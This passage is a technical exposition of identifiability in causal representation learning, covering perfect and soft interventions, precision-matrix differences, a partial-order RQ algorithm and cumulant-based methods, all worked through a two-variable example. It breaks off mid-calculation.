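# Identifying latent causal variables from interventional environments

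## The problem: hidden variables, mixed measurements and several environments

Causal representation learning is a field of statistics and machine learning that tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal links among them, from data in which those variables appear only mixed together. Some researchers call the same task causal disentanglement. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) use the example of photographs of a robot arm. The camera records thousands of pixel values, but a handful of joint angles determine where the arm is. The goal is to recover the angles from the photographs alone and to learn which joints constrain which others. Biologists have a similar problem with cells. Sequencing measures the activity of more than 20,000 human genes, but genes on the same pathway act together. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) argue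 in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* that such a group of genes should count as one causal variable.

Distinct hidden variables can be correlated, so older methods, which looked for statistically independent ones, often used the wrong criterion. For example, pictures that contain a sink tend to contain a mirror as well, yet a person can take down the mirror and leave the sink. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) treats two variables as distinct if someone could intervene on each separately. However, very different sets of hidden variables can explain the same measurements equally well. This ambiguity also matters when a designer wants a system to respond to one hidden variable (the intended feature) and not to another that is correlated with it in training (a proxy). Data gathered under several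 different conditions can remove most of the ambiguity.

### The model and a small example

A latent variable is a quantity that helps generate the data but that nobody measures directly. Let there be d of them, Z₁ to Z_d, and write Z for the whole list. A directed acyclic graph records which latent variable directly causes which: an arrow from Z₂ to Z₁ makes Z₂ a parent of Z₁ and Z₁ a child of Z₂, and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. The ancestors of a variable are its direct and indirect causes. Each variable has a mechanism, i.e., its conditional distribution given its parents, and the joint density is the product of the mechanisms:

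p(z) = p₁(z₁ | parents of z₁) × … × p_d(z_d | parents of z_d)

The analyst sees only X = g(Z), where g is an unknown mixing function. X has at least d coordinates and usually many more. The theory requires g to be injective, so that each observation comes from only one setting of the latent variables.

An environment is a dataset drawn under one fixed setting of the latent mechanisms. In the observational environment, nobody has changed any mechanism. Mechanisms may differ between environments, but the mixing function g stays the same. For example, somebody may restrict a joint of the robot arm, but the camera does not move. Much of what follows depends on this, because if g could change too, a difference between two datasets might come from either the mechanisms or the mixing.

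Squires and colleagues open their paper with a two-variable example that is small enough to check by hand:

Z₂ = e₂
Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁
X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂
X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian noise terms with mean zero and variance one. Z₂ is the cause and Z₁ the effect. Causes are numbered after effects so that the matrices below are upper triangular. Written in terms of the noise, X₁ = −2e₁ + 4e₂ and X₂ = 2e₁ − 3e₂, so X₁ has variance 20, X₂ has variance 13, and their covariance is −16. These three numbers completely determine a mean-zero Gaussian distribution, so a single dataset, however large, provides no further information. The whole difficulty is that the analyst does not know the mixing. If the mixing were known, the analyst could recover the latent variables as Z₁ = X₁/2 + X₂ and Z₂ = X₁ + X₂.

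### Interventions, and what different papers call them

An intervention changes the mechanism of one or more latent variables, called its targets. A single-node intervention has one target, and a multi-node intervention has more than one.

A perfect intervention cuts the target off from its causes but may leave it random. In the example, a perfect intervention on Z₁ could replace Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁ by Z₁ = e₁. A do-intervention is a perfect intervention that fixes the target at a constant value, e.g., Z₁ = 3. A soft intervention changes how the target depends on its causes without removing the dependence, e.g., Z₁ = −½Z₂ + e₁. None of these interventions gives the target a new cause. Z₂ has no causes, so even a change in the variance of e₂ counts as a perfect intervention on it.

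These conditions are harder to meet in some applications than in others. In an example from Squires and colleagues, Z is the internal state of a cell, and each environment exposes cells to a different small molecule. A single-node intervention then requires a molecule that modifies only one cellular mechanism, and a perfect intervention requires the molecule to disrupt that mechanism completely. They do not expect all molecules to be so selective, and suggest filtering for those that are. For the robot arm, Varici and colleagues point out that an intervention on a joint may well be soft, because the joint's range can still depend on the positions of the other joints.

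Terminology varies between papers, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing theorems. "Hard" is the most inconsistent term. Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) use it in *Causal Component Analysis* to mean a do-intervention, while Zhang and colleagues use it for any intervention that removes the dependence on the parents. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, treat "perfect" and "stochastic hard" as synonyms.

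| | Cut off from its causes, still random | Fixed at a constant | Dependence on causes altered but kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | perfect | do | soft |
| Zhang and colleagues | hard | no separate name | soft |
| Varici and colleagues | stochastic hard | do | soft or imperfect |
| Buchholz and colleagues | perfect or stochastic hard | do | imperfect or soft |
| Liang and colleagues | perfect | hard | imperfect |

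"Soft" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. Squires and colleagues use it for the widest category, which includes perfect and do-interventions as special cases, while Liang and colleagues use it for every intervention that leaves the target random, including perfect ones.

### Separate samples or before-and-after pairs

Data from several environments can be paired or unpaired. Paired data contain each sample before and after the intervention, and the noise terms of all variables not intervened on keep their values. Unpaired data consist of separate samples from each environment, so the analyst learns the distribution of X in each environment but not which observations correspond across environments.

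Paired data are far more informative than unpaired data. Suppose someone intervenes on Z₁ in the example and records X before and after, with e₂ unchanged. Only Z₁ changes, and each one-unit increase in it changes X₁ by −2 and X₂ by +2, so a single pair reveals the direction in which Z₁ enters the measurements. Unpaired samples don't provide these before-and-after differences. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists paired data, time series and simultaneous views of the same scene among the alternatives to ordinary interventional datasets.

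It is difficult to measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. In a gene-perturbation experiment, biologists use CRISPR, a tool for targeting chosen genes, to alter one or more genes in each cell, and then measure the activity of thousands of genes by single-cell RNA sequencing. This usually destroys the cell, so each cell can be measured before the perturbation or after it, but not both (Bunne, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport*). As an exception, Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and colleagues (2022), in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells*, drew about a picolitre of fluid from living cells and profiled individual immune cells before and after exposure to a bacterial compound. The technique is delicate. When they tested it on several cell types, 294 of the 588 sequencing libraries they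 prepared passed their quality filter.

Unpaired experiments can be much larger. In *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,664 genes in human immune cells and kept about 2.05 million cells, with a median of 402 cells per perturbation. Each targeted gene defines one environment. According to *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), many such experiments use a barcode, read along with the cell's own genes, to record which perturbation the cell received. The analyst therefore knows which environment each cell belongs to. But the barcode identifies a gene rather than a latent variable, so the intervention target, as defined above, may still be unknown.

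### What it means to identify the latent variables

A model is identifiable if two different settings of its unknowns never produce the same distribution of the data. This definition assumes that the distributions are known exactly, as they would be with infinitely many samples from every environment. Identifiability therefore does not guarantee that an algorithm can come close to the right answer with 402 cells per environment.

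Identifiability in this strict sense is impossible, because X does not depend on the names or units of the latent variables. If we swap the labels of Z₁ and Z₂ and the corresponding inputs of g, X does not change. Nor does it change if we measure Z₂ in units one tenth the size, so that Z₂′ = 10Z₂. The equations become Z₁ = −0.1Z₂′ + e₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 0.2Z₂′ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 0.1Z₂′, which give the same values of X₁ and X₂ as before. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the latent variables and Λ is a diagonal matrix that rescales them, then latent variables PΛZ with mixing function g∘(PΛ)⁻¹ produce the same observations as Z with g. Extra environments do not help, because the same reordering and rescaling work in all of them.

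The best result available in the linear model is therefore identifiability up to permutation and scaling, meaning that every model that fits the data recovers the same latent variables, except for their order and units. Buchholz and colleagues remark that nobody needs more than this, which seems right for most purposes. An angle is the same variable in degrees or radians, and the causal graph changes only in its labels. If the mixing function g and the mechanisms can take any form, "scaling" must also include any smooth, invertible stretching of each axis separately, because g can absorb it. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that interventional data cannot remove this ambiguity.

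Some theorems guarantee only that latent variables are identifiable up to ancestors, meaning that each recovered variable may still be a mixture of the true variable and its direct and indirect causes.

### Why one environment fails

In matrix form the linear model reads Z = AZ + Se, where A holds the causal coefficients, S is a diagonal matrix of noise standard deviations, and e is the list of unit-variance noise terms. Define B₀ = S⁻¹(I − A), with the subscript 0 for the observational environment, so that B₀Z = e. The mixing is linear too, X = GZ, and the pseudoinverse of G, written H, undoes it: Z = HX. Together these give

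B₀HX = e

The data depend on B₀ and H only through their product, B₀H. The precision matrix of X, which is the inverse of its covariance matrix (or the pseudoinverse, when X has more coordinates than Z), equals (B₀H)ᵀ(B₀H). Replacing B₀ with the identity matrix and H with B₀H leaves the product unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. But because the identity matrix is diagonal, the new latent variables are independent, with no causal links between them. Squires and colleagues allow any diagonal matrix with positive entries in place of the identity, so that they can keep a fixed convention for the scale of H.

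In the example, B₀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), H has rows (½, 1) and (1, 1), and B₀H has rows (1.5, 2) and (1, 1). The alternative latent variables are W₁ = 1.5X₁ + 2X₂ and W₂ = X₁ + X₂, which are the noise terms e₁ and e₂. Then X₁ = −2W₁ + 4W₂ and X₂ = 2W₁ − 3W₂, which again have variances 20 and 13 and covariance −16. An analyst with only this dataset could conclude that neither hidden variable affects the other, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

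Even knowing the mixing function would not be enough to determine the causal direction. Let Z₁ be the cause, with variance 2, and let Z₂ equal −½Z₁ plus independent noise of variance ½. Z₁ and Z₂ have the same joint Gaussian distribution as before, but the arrow is reversed. This ambiguity also occurs in ordinary causal inference, where observational data alone often do not determine the direction of an arrow even when every variable is observed. Causal representation learning has this ambiguity as well as the ambiguity of the mixing.

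If the noise is non-Gaussian, independent component analysis, the classical method for separating independent sources from a linear mixture, can recover the noise terms and the product B₀H, up to order and scale, but it cannot split the product into its two factors. If the mixing function is nonlinear and unrestricted, even the noise terms cannot be recovered, because nonlinear independent component analysis is not identifiable from a single dataset, as Liang and colleagues note. For polynomial mixing, Zhang and colleagues show that one observational dataset determines the latent variables only up to an invertible linear transformation, and they give an example in which any causal graph can explain the data.

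A second environment helps rule out rival models, because each must now fit both datasets with the same mixing function. Suppose a perfect intervention replaces Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁ with Z₁ = e₁. The variances of X₁ and X₂ fall to 8 and 5, and their covariance becomes −6. In the rival model with independent latent variables, W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and W₂ = Z₂ now have covariance 1. The intervention would therefore have to add a causal link to a graph that had none, which an intervention by definition cannot do. In the model with the arrow reversed, the variance of Z₁ has fallen from 2 to 1 and Z₂ no longer depends on Z₁. Both mechanisms would have changed, but a single-node intervention changes only one.

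At least one false model still fits both datasets. It treats 2Z₁ + Z₂ as the cause and Z₁ − 2Z₂ as the effect, although each is a mixture of the true variables. The supposed cause has variance 5 in both environments. The supposed effect depends on it in the observational environment but is independent of it after the intervention, just as it would be after a perfect intervention on the effect. Ruling out this model requires an environment that acts on Z₂. If the variance of e₂ drops to ¼, for example, the variance of 2Z₁ + Z₂ falls to 4.25 and the coefficient linking it to Z₁ − 2Z₂ also changes, so a single-node intervention in the false model can no longer explain the data. The environments then consist of the observational one and one perfect intervention for each latent variable, which Squires and colleagues prove is always enough in the linear case.

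## Why one perfect intervention per latent is enough in the linear case

Squires and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough to identify the latent variables, the causal graph, its coefficients and the mixing, all up to permutation and scaling. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. The learner does not need to know which latent variable each environment targets. The proof gives an algorithm that computes the model from the covariance matrices of X.

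The theorem assumes that:

- the latent variables follow the linear model Z = AZ + Se on a directed acyclic graph, with uncorrelated noise terms of mean zero;
- the mixing X = GZ is linear, injective and free of measurement noise, and stays the same in every environment;
- each interventional environment has exactly one target, and every latent variable is the target of at least one environment;
- every intervention is perfect and leaves its target random, with a positive variance.

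The graph may have any number of arrows, and every measurement may depend on every latent variable. Many earlier methods needed some measurements that depend on only one latent variable. An earlier theorem by Liu and colleagues (2022) avoids that requirement, but Squires and colleagues calculate that in the linear setting it needs two interventions per latent variable and a graph with no more arrows than latent variables. Eberhardt and colleagues (2005) showed that finding the graph could take d − 1 single-node interventions even if the d latent variables were directly measurable, so the unknown mixing adds only one intervention.

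The noise may be Gaussian, because the proof uses only covariance matrices. But for the same reason, some interventions provide no usable information. Shifting the mean of a latent variable that has no causes, without changing its variance, leaves the covariance matrix of X unchanged. The theorem also does not cover do-interventions, because they reduce the target's variance to zero.

### Each mechanism contributes one term to the precision matrix

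As before, let B₀ = S⁻¹(I − A) and let H be the pseudoinverse of G, so that Z = HX, B₀HX = e, and the observational precision matrix is Θ₀ = (B₀H)ᵀ(B₀H). Write hᵢ for the i-th row of H and rᵢ for the i-th row of B₀H. Then hᵢ·X is the latent variable Zᵢ, and rᵢ·X is its noise term eᵢ. Multiplying out the product gives

Θ₀ = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + … + r_d r_dᵀ

Here rrᵀ is the outer product of r with itself, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of r times the j-th. Every row is a multiple of r, so the matrix has rank one (rank is the number of independent directions among the rows).

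Each term in the sum depends on only one mechanism. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in Zᵢ, then

rᵢ = (hᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼhⱼ) / sᵢ

where the sum runs over the parents of Zᵢ. An intervention on Zᵢ changes the coefficients Aᵢⱼ and the scale sᵢ, so it changes rᵢ and leaves every other term alone. If r is the target's vector in the observational environment and r′ its vector in environment k, the other d − 1 terms cancel when we subtract:

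Θₖ − Θ₀ = r′r′ᵀ − rrᵀ

The rest of the proof builds on this identity. After a perfect intervention the target has no parents, so r′ is a multiple of hᵢ. If the target is a root, meaning it had no parents before the intervention, r is also a multiple of hᵢ and the difference has rank 1. If the target had parents, r also contains their rows of H and points in another direction, so the difference has rank 2 regardless of the number of parents.

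A single precision matrix is a sum of outer products, but the individual terms cannot be recovered from it. In the two-variable example of the previous section, B₀H has rows (1.5, 2) and (1, 1), and the sum of their outer products is the matrix with rows (3.25, 4) and (4, 5). The vectors (1.7, 2) and (0.6, 1) give the same sum, as do infinitely many other pairs. This is the matrix form of a well-known obstacle in independent component analysis. Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that rotating independent Gaussian sources of equal variance does not change the distribution of the data. Subtracting two precision matrices helps because it removes all the terms that the two environments share.

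Covariance matrices would be less convenient. The covariance matrix of X is also a sum of d rank-one terms, one for each noise variable, but each term describes how that noise spreads through the whole graph to the measurements. An intervention on Z₁ alters every path that runs through Z₁, so it also alters the terms of Z₁'s ancestors. In the example, e₂ enters the measurements (X₁, X₂) with weights (4, −3) in the observational environment but (2, −1) after a perfect intervention on Z₁, even though the mechanism of Z₂ is unchanged. Ouyang, Wang and Seigal (2026) choose precision matrices for the same reason in *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery*.

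Ouyang and colleagues study variables that the analyst measures directly, so hᵢ is the i-th coordinate axis. The analyst therefore knows in advance what the term of a root looks like, and only has to find out which variables have such a term. The analyst also chooses, and so knows, several targets per environment, which makes about log₂ d interventional environments enough, e.g., three for eight variables. In the mixed case, the vectors hᵢ are unknown, and the analyst has to learn them from the interventions.

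### Solving the two-variable example

The example has Z₂ = e₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂. Environment 1 cuts the variance of Z₂ from 1 to ¼, and environment 2 replaces the mechanism of Z₁ with independent noise of variance ¼. The learner can compute the middle two columns of this table from data but does not know the last column.

| Environment | Variance of X₁, variance of X₂, covariance | Rows of the precision matrix | Vectors whose outer products add up to it |
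|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (observational) | 20, 13, −16 | (3.25, 4), (4, 5) | (1.5, 2) and (1, 1) |
| 1 (target Z₂) | 8, 6.25, −7 | (6.25, 7), (7, 8) | (1.5, 2) and (2, 2) |
| 2 (target Z₁) | 5, 2, −3 | (2, 3), (3, 5) | (1, 2) and (1, 1) |

Every entry of Θ₁ − Θ₀ equals 3, so the difference is 3 times the outer product of (1, 1) with itself. It has rank 1, so the learner can infer that environment 1 targets a root and that this root is a multiple of X₁ + X₂. This is correct, since Z₂ = X₁ + X₂.

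The rows of Θ₂ − Θ₀ are (−1.25, −1) and (−1, 0). The determinant is −1, so the rank is 2, and the target of environment 2 must have a parent. With two latent variables, that parent can only be Z₂.

It remains to find Z₁ itself. Environment 2 leaves the root's mechanism alone, so Θ₂ consists of some multiple c of the outer product of (1, 1) plus one further rank-one term. The learner can find c by requiring that the remainder has rank one, i.e., determinant zero:

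(2 − c)(5 − c) − (3 − c)² = 1 − c = 0

Hence c = 1. The remainder has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so it is the outer product of (1, 2) with itself. The intervention was perfect, so this vector is a multiple of h₁, and Z₁ is a multiple of X₁ + 2X₂. This is correct, since X₁ + 2X₂ = 2Z₁.

The theorem requires perfect interventions because of this step. If environment 2 had only weakened the dependence, to Z₁ = −½Z₂ + ½e₁, the same calculation would have produced the vector (2, 3), and the learner would have wrongly identified 2X₁ + 3X₂ = 2Z₁ + Z₂ as a latent variable.

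The causal coefficient comes from the observational environment. Subtracting the outer product of (1, 1) from Θ₀ leaves the outer product of (1.5, 2), so e₁ = 1.5X₁ + 2X₂. Since Z₁ = ½X₁ + X₂ and Z₂ = X₁ + X₂, this means e₁ = Z₁ + Z₂, which rearranges to the original equation Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁.

The data also contain more numbers than the model has unknowns. Three two-by-two covariance matrices supply nine numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: two in H once the units are fixed, three in B₀, and two new variances. The two extra numbers provide two checks, that Θ₁ − Θ₀ has determinant zero and that c has the same value in Θ₀ and Θ₂. Data that fail either check cannot come from a linear model with these two interventions.

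### The algorithm for any number of latent variables

With more latent variables, the learner finds them one at a time, causes before effects. Take the chain Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁, with one perfect intervention on each variable. The row span of a matrix is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding its rows. By the identity above, the three differences have the following row spans:

| Target | Row span of Θₖ − Θ₀ | Dimension at the start | After removing Z₃ | After removing Z₃ and Z₂ |
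|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₃ | h₃ | 1 | – | – |
| Z₂ | h₂ and h₃ | 2 | 1 | – |
| Z₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At the start, only the environment that targets Z₃ has a one-dimensional difference, so the algorithm picks it. It scales the direction of h₃ to length one and stores the result as q₃. It then projects q₃ out of the remaining differences by removing the component along q₃ from every vector in their row spans. This leaves one direction in the environment that targets Z₂, the part of h₂ orthogonal to q₃, which becomes q₂. The environment that targets Z₁ still has two directions, because that part of h₂ also contributes to its difference. Projecting out q₂ leaves one direction, which becomes q₁.

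Squires and colleagues prove that this works for every graph. With perfect interventions, a difference shrinks to one dimension exactly when the algorithm has found all the parents of its target. Because the graph has no cycles, at least one remaining variable always has all its parents found, so the algorithm can continue until it has found every variable.

The algorithm may find one variable before another even if neither is an ancestor of the other, as when a graph has two roots. So each time it adds a variable, it tests every variable it found earlier by repeating the projection without that earlier variable's direction. If the difference is still one-dimensional, the algorithm drops the earlier variable. The remaining variables are all ancestors of the new one and include all its parents, so adding their ancestors gives the full set of its ancestors. The result is a partial order that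 specifies which latent variables are ancestors of which.

The directions q₁ to q_d form the matrix Q in what Squires and colleagues call a partial-order RQ decomposition. The ordinary RQ decomposition factors a matrix H into a product RQ, where the rows of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The computation goes through the rows of H in a fixed order, removes from each row its components along the directions already found, and rescales what is left to length one. R is an upper triangular matrix containing the coefficients needed to rebuild the rows of H from the rows of Q.

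The partial-order version removes from hᵢ only the components along the directions of Zᵢ's ancestors. If neither of two latent variables is an ancestor of the other, their directions can be at any angle. Forcing them to be orthogonal would make the result depend on their order. Since hᵢ can be rebuilt from qᵢ and the directions of Zᵢ's ancestors, all other entries in the i-th row of R are zero.

If the algorithm stopped here, it would have identified the latent variables up to ancestors, since qᵢ·X is a mixture of Zᵢ and its ancestors. To undo the mixture it has to find R. It first rewrites each precision matrix in the coordinates given by Q:

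(Q†)ᵀ Θₖ Q† = (BₖR)ᵀ(BₖR)

where Q† is the pseudoinverse of Q, and Bₖ is the counterpart of B₀ in environment k. Both Bₖ and R are upper triangular with positive diagonal entries, and so is their product. Every positive definite matrix M can be written as UᵀU for exactly one such matrix U, called its Cholesky factor. The algorithm can therefore compute Cₖ = BₖR exactly (apart from harmless choices of sign and order). The rotations that made a single precision matrix ambiguous are no longer possible, because they would destroy the triangular shape.

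Bₖ and B₀ differ only in the target's row, so Cₖ and C₀ also differ only in that row, and the learner can use this to tell which recovered variable environment k targets. After a perfect intervention, the target's row of Bₖ has a single nonzero entry, on the diagonal, so the target's row of Cₖ is a multiple of the corresponding row of R. Each environment therefore determines one row of R, up to scale.

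In the two-variable example, q₂ points along (1, 1) and q₁ along (−1, 1), each divided by √2. After multiplication by 2√2 to clear the fractions, the Cholesky factors are:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | (1, 7) | (0, 4) |
| C₁ | (1, 7) | (0, 8) |
| C₂ | (2, 6) | (0, 4) |

C₁ differs from C₀ only in row 2, and C₂ only in row 1, so environment 1 targets Z₂ and environment 2 targets Z₁. Row 1 of C₂ gives h₁ proportional to 2q₁ + 6q₂, which points along (4, 8), or equivalently (1, 2). Row 2 of C₁ gives h₂ along (1, 1). Squires and colleagues fix the units by setting the largest entry in each row of H to 1, which gives the rows (½, 1) and (1, 1), matching the H of the example. Another Cholesky factorisation, of Θ₀ in the coordinates of the recovered latent variables, gives B₀ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its nonzero off-diagonal entry represents the arrow from Z₂ to Z₁.

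Once the units are fixed, only the numbering of the variables can vary. Causes must have higher numbers than their effects, so only one numbering is possible if there is an arrow between every pair of variables, while any numbering works if there are no arrows.

### The number of latent variables, repeated targets and the observational environment

So far we have assumed that the learner knows d, has one environment per target, and knows which environment is observational. Squires and colleagues argue that the learner can get all three from the data.

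The number of latent variables, d, is the rank of any of the precision matrices. When there are more measurements than latent variables, X lies in a d-dimensional subspace, so its covariance matrix has rank d and no ordinary inverse. The pseudoinverse inverts it within that subspace and is zero outside it. Squires and colleagues check that the formula Θₖ = HᵀBₖᵀBₖH still holds. This way of finding d is fragile because it assumes no measurement noise. A little independent noise in every sensor would raise the rank to the number of sensors. The version of the algorithm that they run on finite samples instead sets d equal to the number of interventional environments.

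To find repeated targets, the learner compares the precision matrices of the interventional environments. If two perfect interventions hit the same variable, both replace the old term with a multiple of hᵢhᵢᵀ, so their precision matrices differ by a matrix of rank 1. If the targets differ, the difference has rank at least 2, except at coincidental parameter values. The learner can then keep one environment per target. Squires and colleagues say this test works even when the learner doesn't know which environment is observational. However, the observational precision matrix also differs from that of an intervention on a root by a matrix of rank 1, as Θ₀ and Θ₁ do in the example, so the learner could mistake the two environments for interventions on the same variable.

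The paper's rule for finding the observational environment needs a similar caveat, because it can produce a tie. The learner subtracts each environment's precision matrix from each of the others and adds up the ranks of the differences. The observational environment is supposed to have the lowest total, because it differs from each of the others in one mechanism, whereas two interventions with different targets differ from each other in two. But in the example, Θ₀ and Θ₁ both have a total of 3, and Θ₂ has a total of 4. Θ₁ and Θ₂ differ in both mechanisms, but the rank of their difference cannot exceed 2 because the matrices are two-by-two. The same kind of tie occurs with more latent variables whenever one of them is the only parent of all the rest.

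The example still has only one solution, in which Θ₀ is the observational matrix. Θ₂ cannot be observational, because its differences from the other two matrices both have rank 2, which would mean that no environment targets a root. If Θ₁ were observational, the root's term would have to be the same in Θ₁ and Θ₂, but the outer product of (1, 1) has coefficient 4 in Θ₁ and 1 in Θ₂. In many experiments this reasoning is unnecessary, because the experimenter knows which samples were the controls.

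The ranks can also reveal a violation of the assumptions. If every environment has a single target, each difference Θₖ − Θ₀ has rank at most 2, so a higher rank rules the model out, although a rank of 2 or less does not confirm it. Squires and colleagues give the example of a graph without arrows in which every intervention has two targets. All the differences then have rank 2, as they would for single-target interventions on variables with parents.

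### More latent variables than measurements

The algorithm depends on the matrix H, which turns measurements back into latent variables. If there are more latent variables than measurements, H doesn't exist, because different settings of Z produce the same X. In *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024) prove that one perfect intervention per latent variable is still enough to recover the graph, the coefficients and the mixing matrix, for any number of latent variables and at least two measurements. But they require independent, non-Gaussian noise and generic parameters, meaning that the result can fail for exceptional combinations of coefficients.

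Cumulants are a sequence of arrays that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the covariance matrix. The third and fourth reflect its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. Let aᵢ be the i-th column of G(I − A)⁻¹, which contains the effect on each measurement of one unit of noise in Zᵢ, including the effect that passes through other latent variables. If the noise terms are independent, the cumulant of X of order m is

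c₁ a₁⊗…⊗a₁ + … + c_d a_d⊗…⊗a_d

where each product has m factors, and cᵢ is the order-m cumulant of the noise in Zᵢ. For m = 2 this is the covariance matrix, with the same rotation ambiguity as before. For higher orders the ambiguity can disappear. If the vectors aᵢ are linearly independent, an order of three is already enough to recover them, up to order and scale, provided that none of the cᵢ is zero.

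Outer products of vectors with themselves can be linearly independent even when the vectors are not. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its outer product with itself is not a linear combination of the other two outer products. Leyes Carreno and colleagues use this to show that, for d latent variables, cumulants of order 3(d − 1) always suffice if no two of the vectors are parallel. For three latent variables, that is order six. Much lower orders work for generic mixing matrices. By a formula the paper cites, third-order cumulants of ten measurements can separate up to 21 latent variables.

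Decomposing the cumulants separately in each environment gives the columns aᵢ in an unknown order and with unknown scales, so the algorithm must match them across environments. Compared with the observational environment, an intervention on Zₖ changes the scale of Zₖ's column but not its direction. The columns of Zₖ's ancestors change direction, because part of their effect used to reach the measurements through Zₖ. All other columns stay the same up to sign. To match the ancestors' columns, the algorithm tries orders and signs until the difference between the two matrices of columns has rank one, which for generic parameters happens only for the correct match. A full search for d latent variables covers 2ᵈ × d! possibilities, or 645,120 when d = 7. When there are at least as many measurements as latent variables, comparing rows of the pseudoinverses directly avoids the search.

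The causal effects then follow by subtraction. A perfect intervention on Zᵢ removes exactly the part of Zⱼ's effect on the measurements that used to pass through Zᵢ. Hence, for any one measurement,

total effect of Zⱼ on Zᵢ = (effect of Zⱼ before − effect of Zⱼ after) / (effect of Zᵢ)

In the two-variable example, one unit of Z₂ changes X₁ by 4 in the observational environment and by 2 after the intervention on Z₁. One unit of Z₁ changes X₁ by −2. The total effect of Z₂ on Z₁ is therefore (4 − 2)/(−2) = −1, which is the correct value. The total effects form the matrix (I − A)⁻¹. Inverting it gives I − A, and therefore A. Multiplying the observational matrix of columns by I − A gives G.

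The method needs non-Gaussian noise because a Gaussian distribution has no nonzero cumulants beyond the second. With Gaussian noise, the learner has only means and covariance matrices, which may not be enough to identify the model. Suppose there are two measurements and three latent variables, with an arrow between every pair of latent variables. The model has twelve unknowns: six entries of G, three causal coefficients, and three interventional variances (the observational variances only fix the units). The four covariance matrices supply twelve numbers, but at most eleven are independent, because the difference between the observational matrix and the one for the intervention on the root must have determinant zero. A continuous family of models therefore fits the data.

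Covariance matrices are enough for some graphs with more latent variables than measurements. If the three latent variables in this example are independent, each intervention gives the direction of one column of G, and the observational covariance matrix then determines the lengths of the columns. But the learner does not know the graph in advance, so a general guarantee must also cover graphs for which covariance matrices are not enough.

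When there are no more latent variables than measurements, the cumulant theorem by Leyes Carreno and colleagues is weaker than the one by Squires and colleagues, which allows Gaussian noise. The cumulant theorem requires every noise term to be non-Gaussian. Leyes Carreno and colleagues suggest that it may extend to some Gaussian noise terms, but this would need further conditions on the mixing. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) gives an example of a mixing matrix that the data cannot identify, even though the sources have no causal links between them and only one is Gaussian.

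## What stays mixed when an intervention is missing or soft

The theorem of Squires and colleagues needs a perfect intervention on every latent variable, which real experiments often lack. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) argue in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that both parts of this requirement are hard to meet. Experimenters can hardly target a latent variable they haven't yet discovered, and they may be unable to cut it off from its causes. If an intervention is missing or soft, some of the recovered variables may be mixtures of the true ones, and often this can't be detected from the data.

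### A latent variable that no environment targets

Return to the two-variable example, in which Z₂ = e₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁. Suppose the analyst has only the observational environment and environment 1, which cuts the variance of Z₂ from 1 to ¼. Nobody has intervened on Z₁. Pick any number c and define W = Z₁ + cZ₂. Then

W = (c − 1)Z₂ + e₁

in both environments. A model with latent variables W and Z₂ therefore fits the data exactly as well as the true one, and it also explains environment 1 as a single-node intervention on Z₂. If c = 1, the arrow disappears and W = Z₁ + Z₂ is independent of Z₂. Squires and colleagues use this case as their counterexample. If c = 2, Z₂ raises W by one unit instead of lowering it. A preference for simple graphs would make things worse, because the simplest model in the family, the one without an arrow, is false.

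The same substitution works in larger models. Let Zᵢ be a latent variable that no environment targets, let Zⱼ be any other variable that is not a descendant of Zᵢ, and define W = Zᵢ + cZⱼ. The mechanism of W is that of Zᵢ with cZⱼ added, so it is the same in every environment. The children of Zᵢ now depend on W − cZⱼ and may gain an arrow from Zⱼ. But their mechanisms still change only in the environments that target them, and a perfect intervention on a child still removes all its incoming arrows. No cycle arises, because Zⱼ is not a descendant of Zᵢ.

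A latent variable that no intervention targets may stay mixed with any of its non-descendants. The only exception is a variable that has all the others as descendants, and a graph has at most one of those. So if two or more latent variables lack an intervention, the linear model is not identifiable under any noise distribution.

Squires and colleagues use a case of this substitution to prove that fewer than d single-node interventions are not enough in the worst case. In their proof, the untargeted variable has at least one parent and no children, and its noise term replaces it. The false model then has the wrong ancestors as well as the wrong variables. The bound applies only to single-node interventions, and environments that change several latent variables at once can avoid it.

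### When only the common cause lacks an intervention

In the remaining case, the untargeted variable is an ancestor of all the others. In the example, this means intervening only on Z₁. This leaves the observational environment and environment 2, in which Z₁ is independent noise of variance ¼. The difference between the two precision matrices has rank 2, which shows that the target has a parent. Squires and colleagues point out that the graph and the target are therefore identifiable, but add that preliminary computations suggest the coefficients and the mixing are not.

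A short calculation confirms this for the example. Whatever the cause is, its variance must be the same in both environments, because nobody has intervened on it. The variance of aZ₁ + bZ₂ is 2a² − 2ab + b² in the observational environment and ¼a² + b² after the intervention. Setting the two equal gives

a(7a − 8b) = 0

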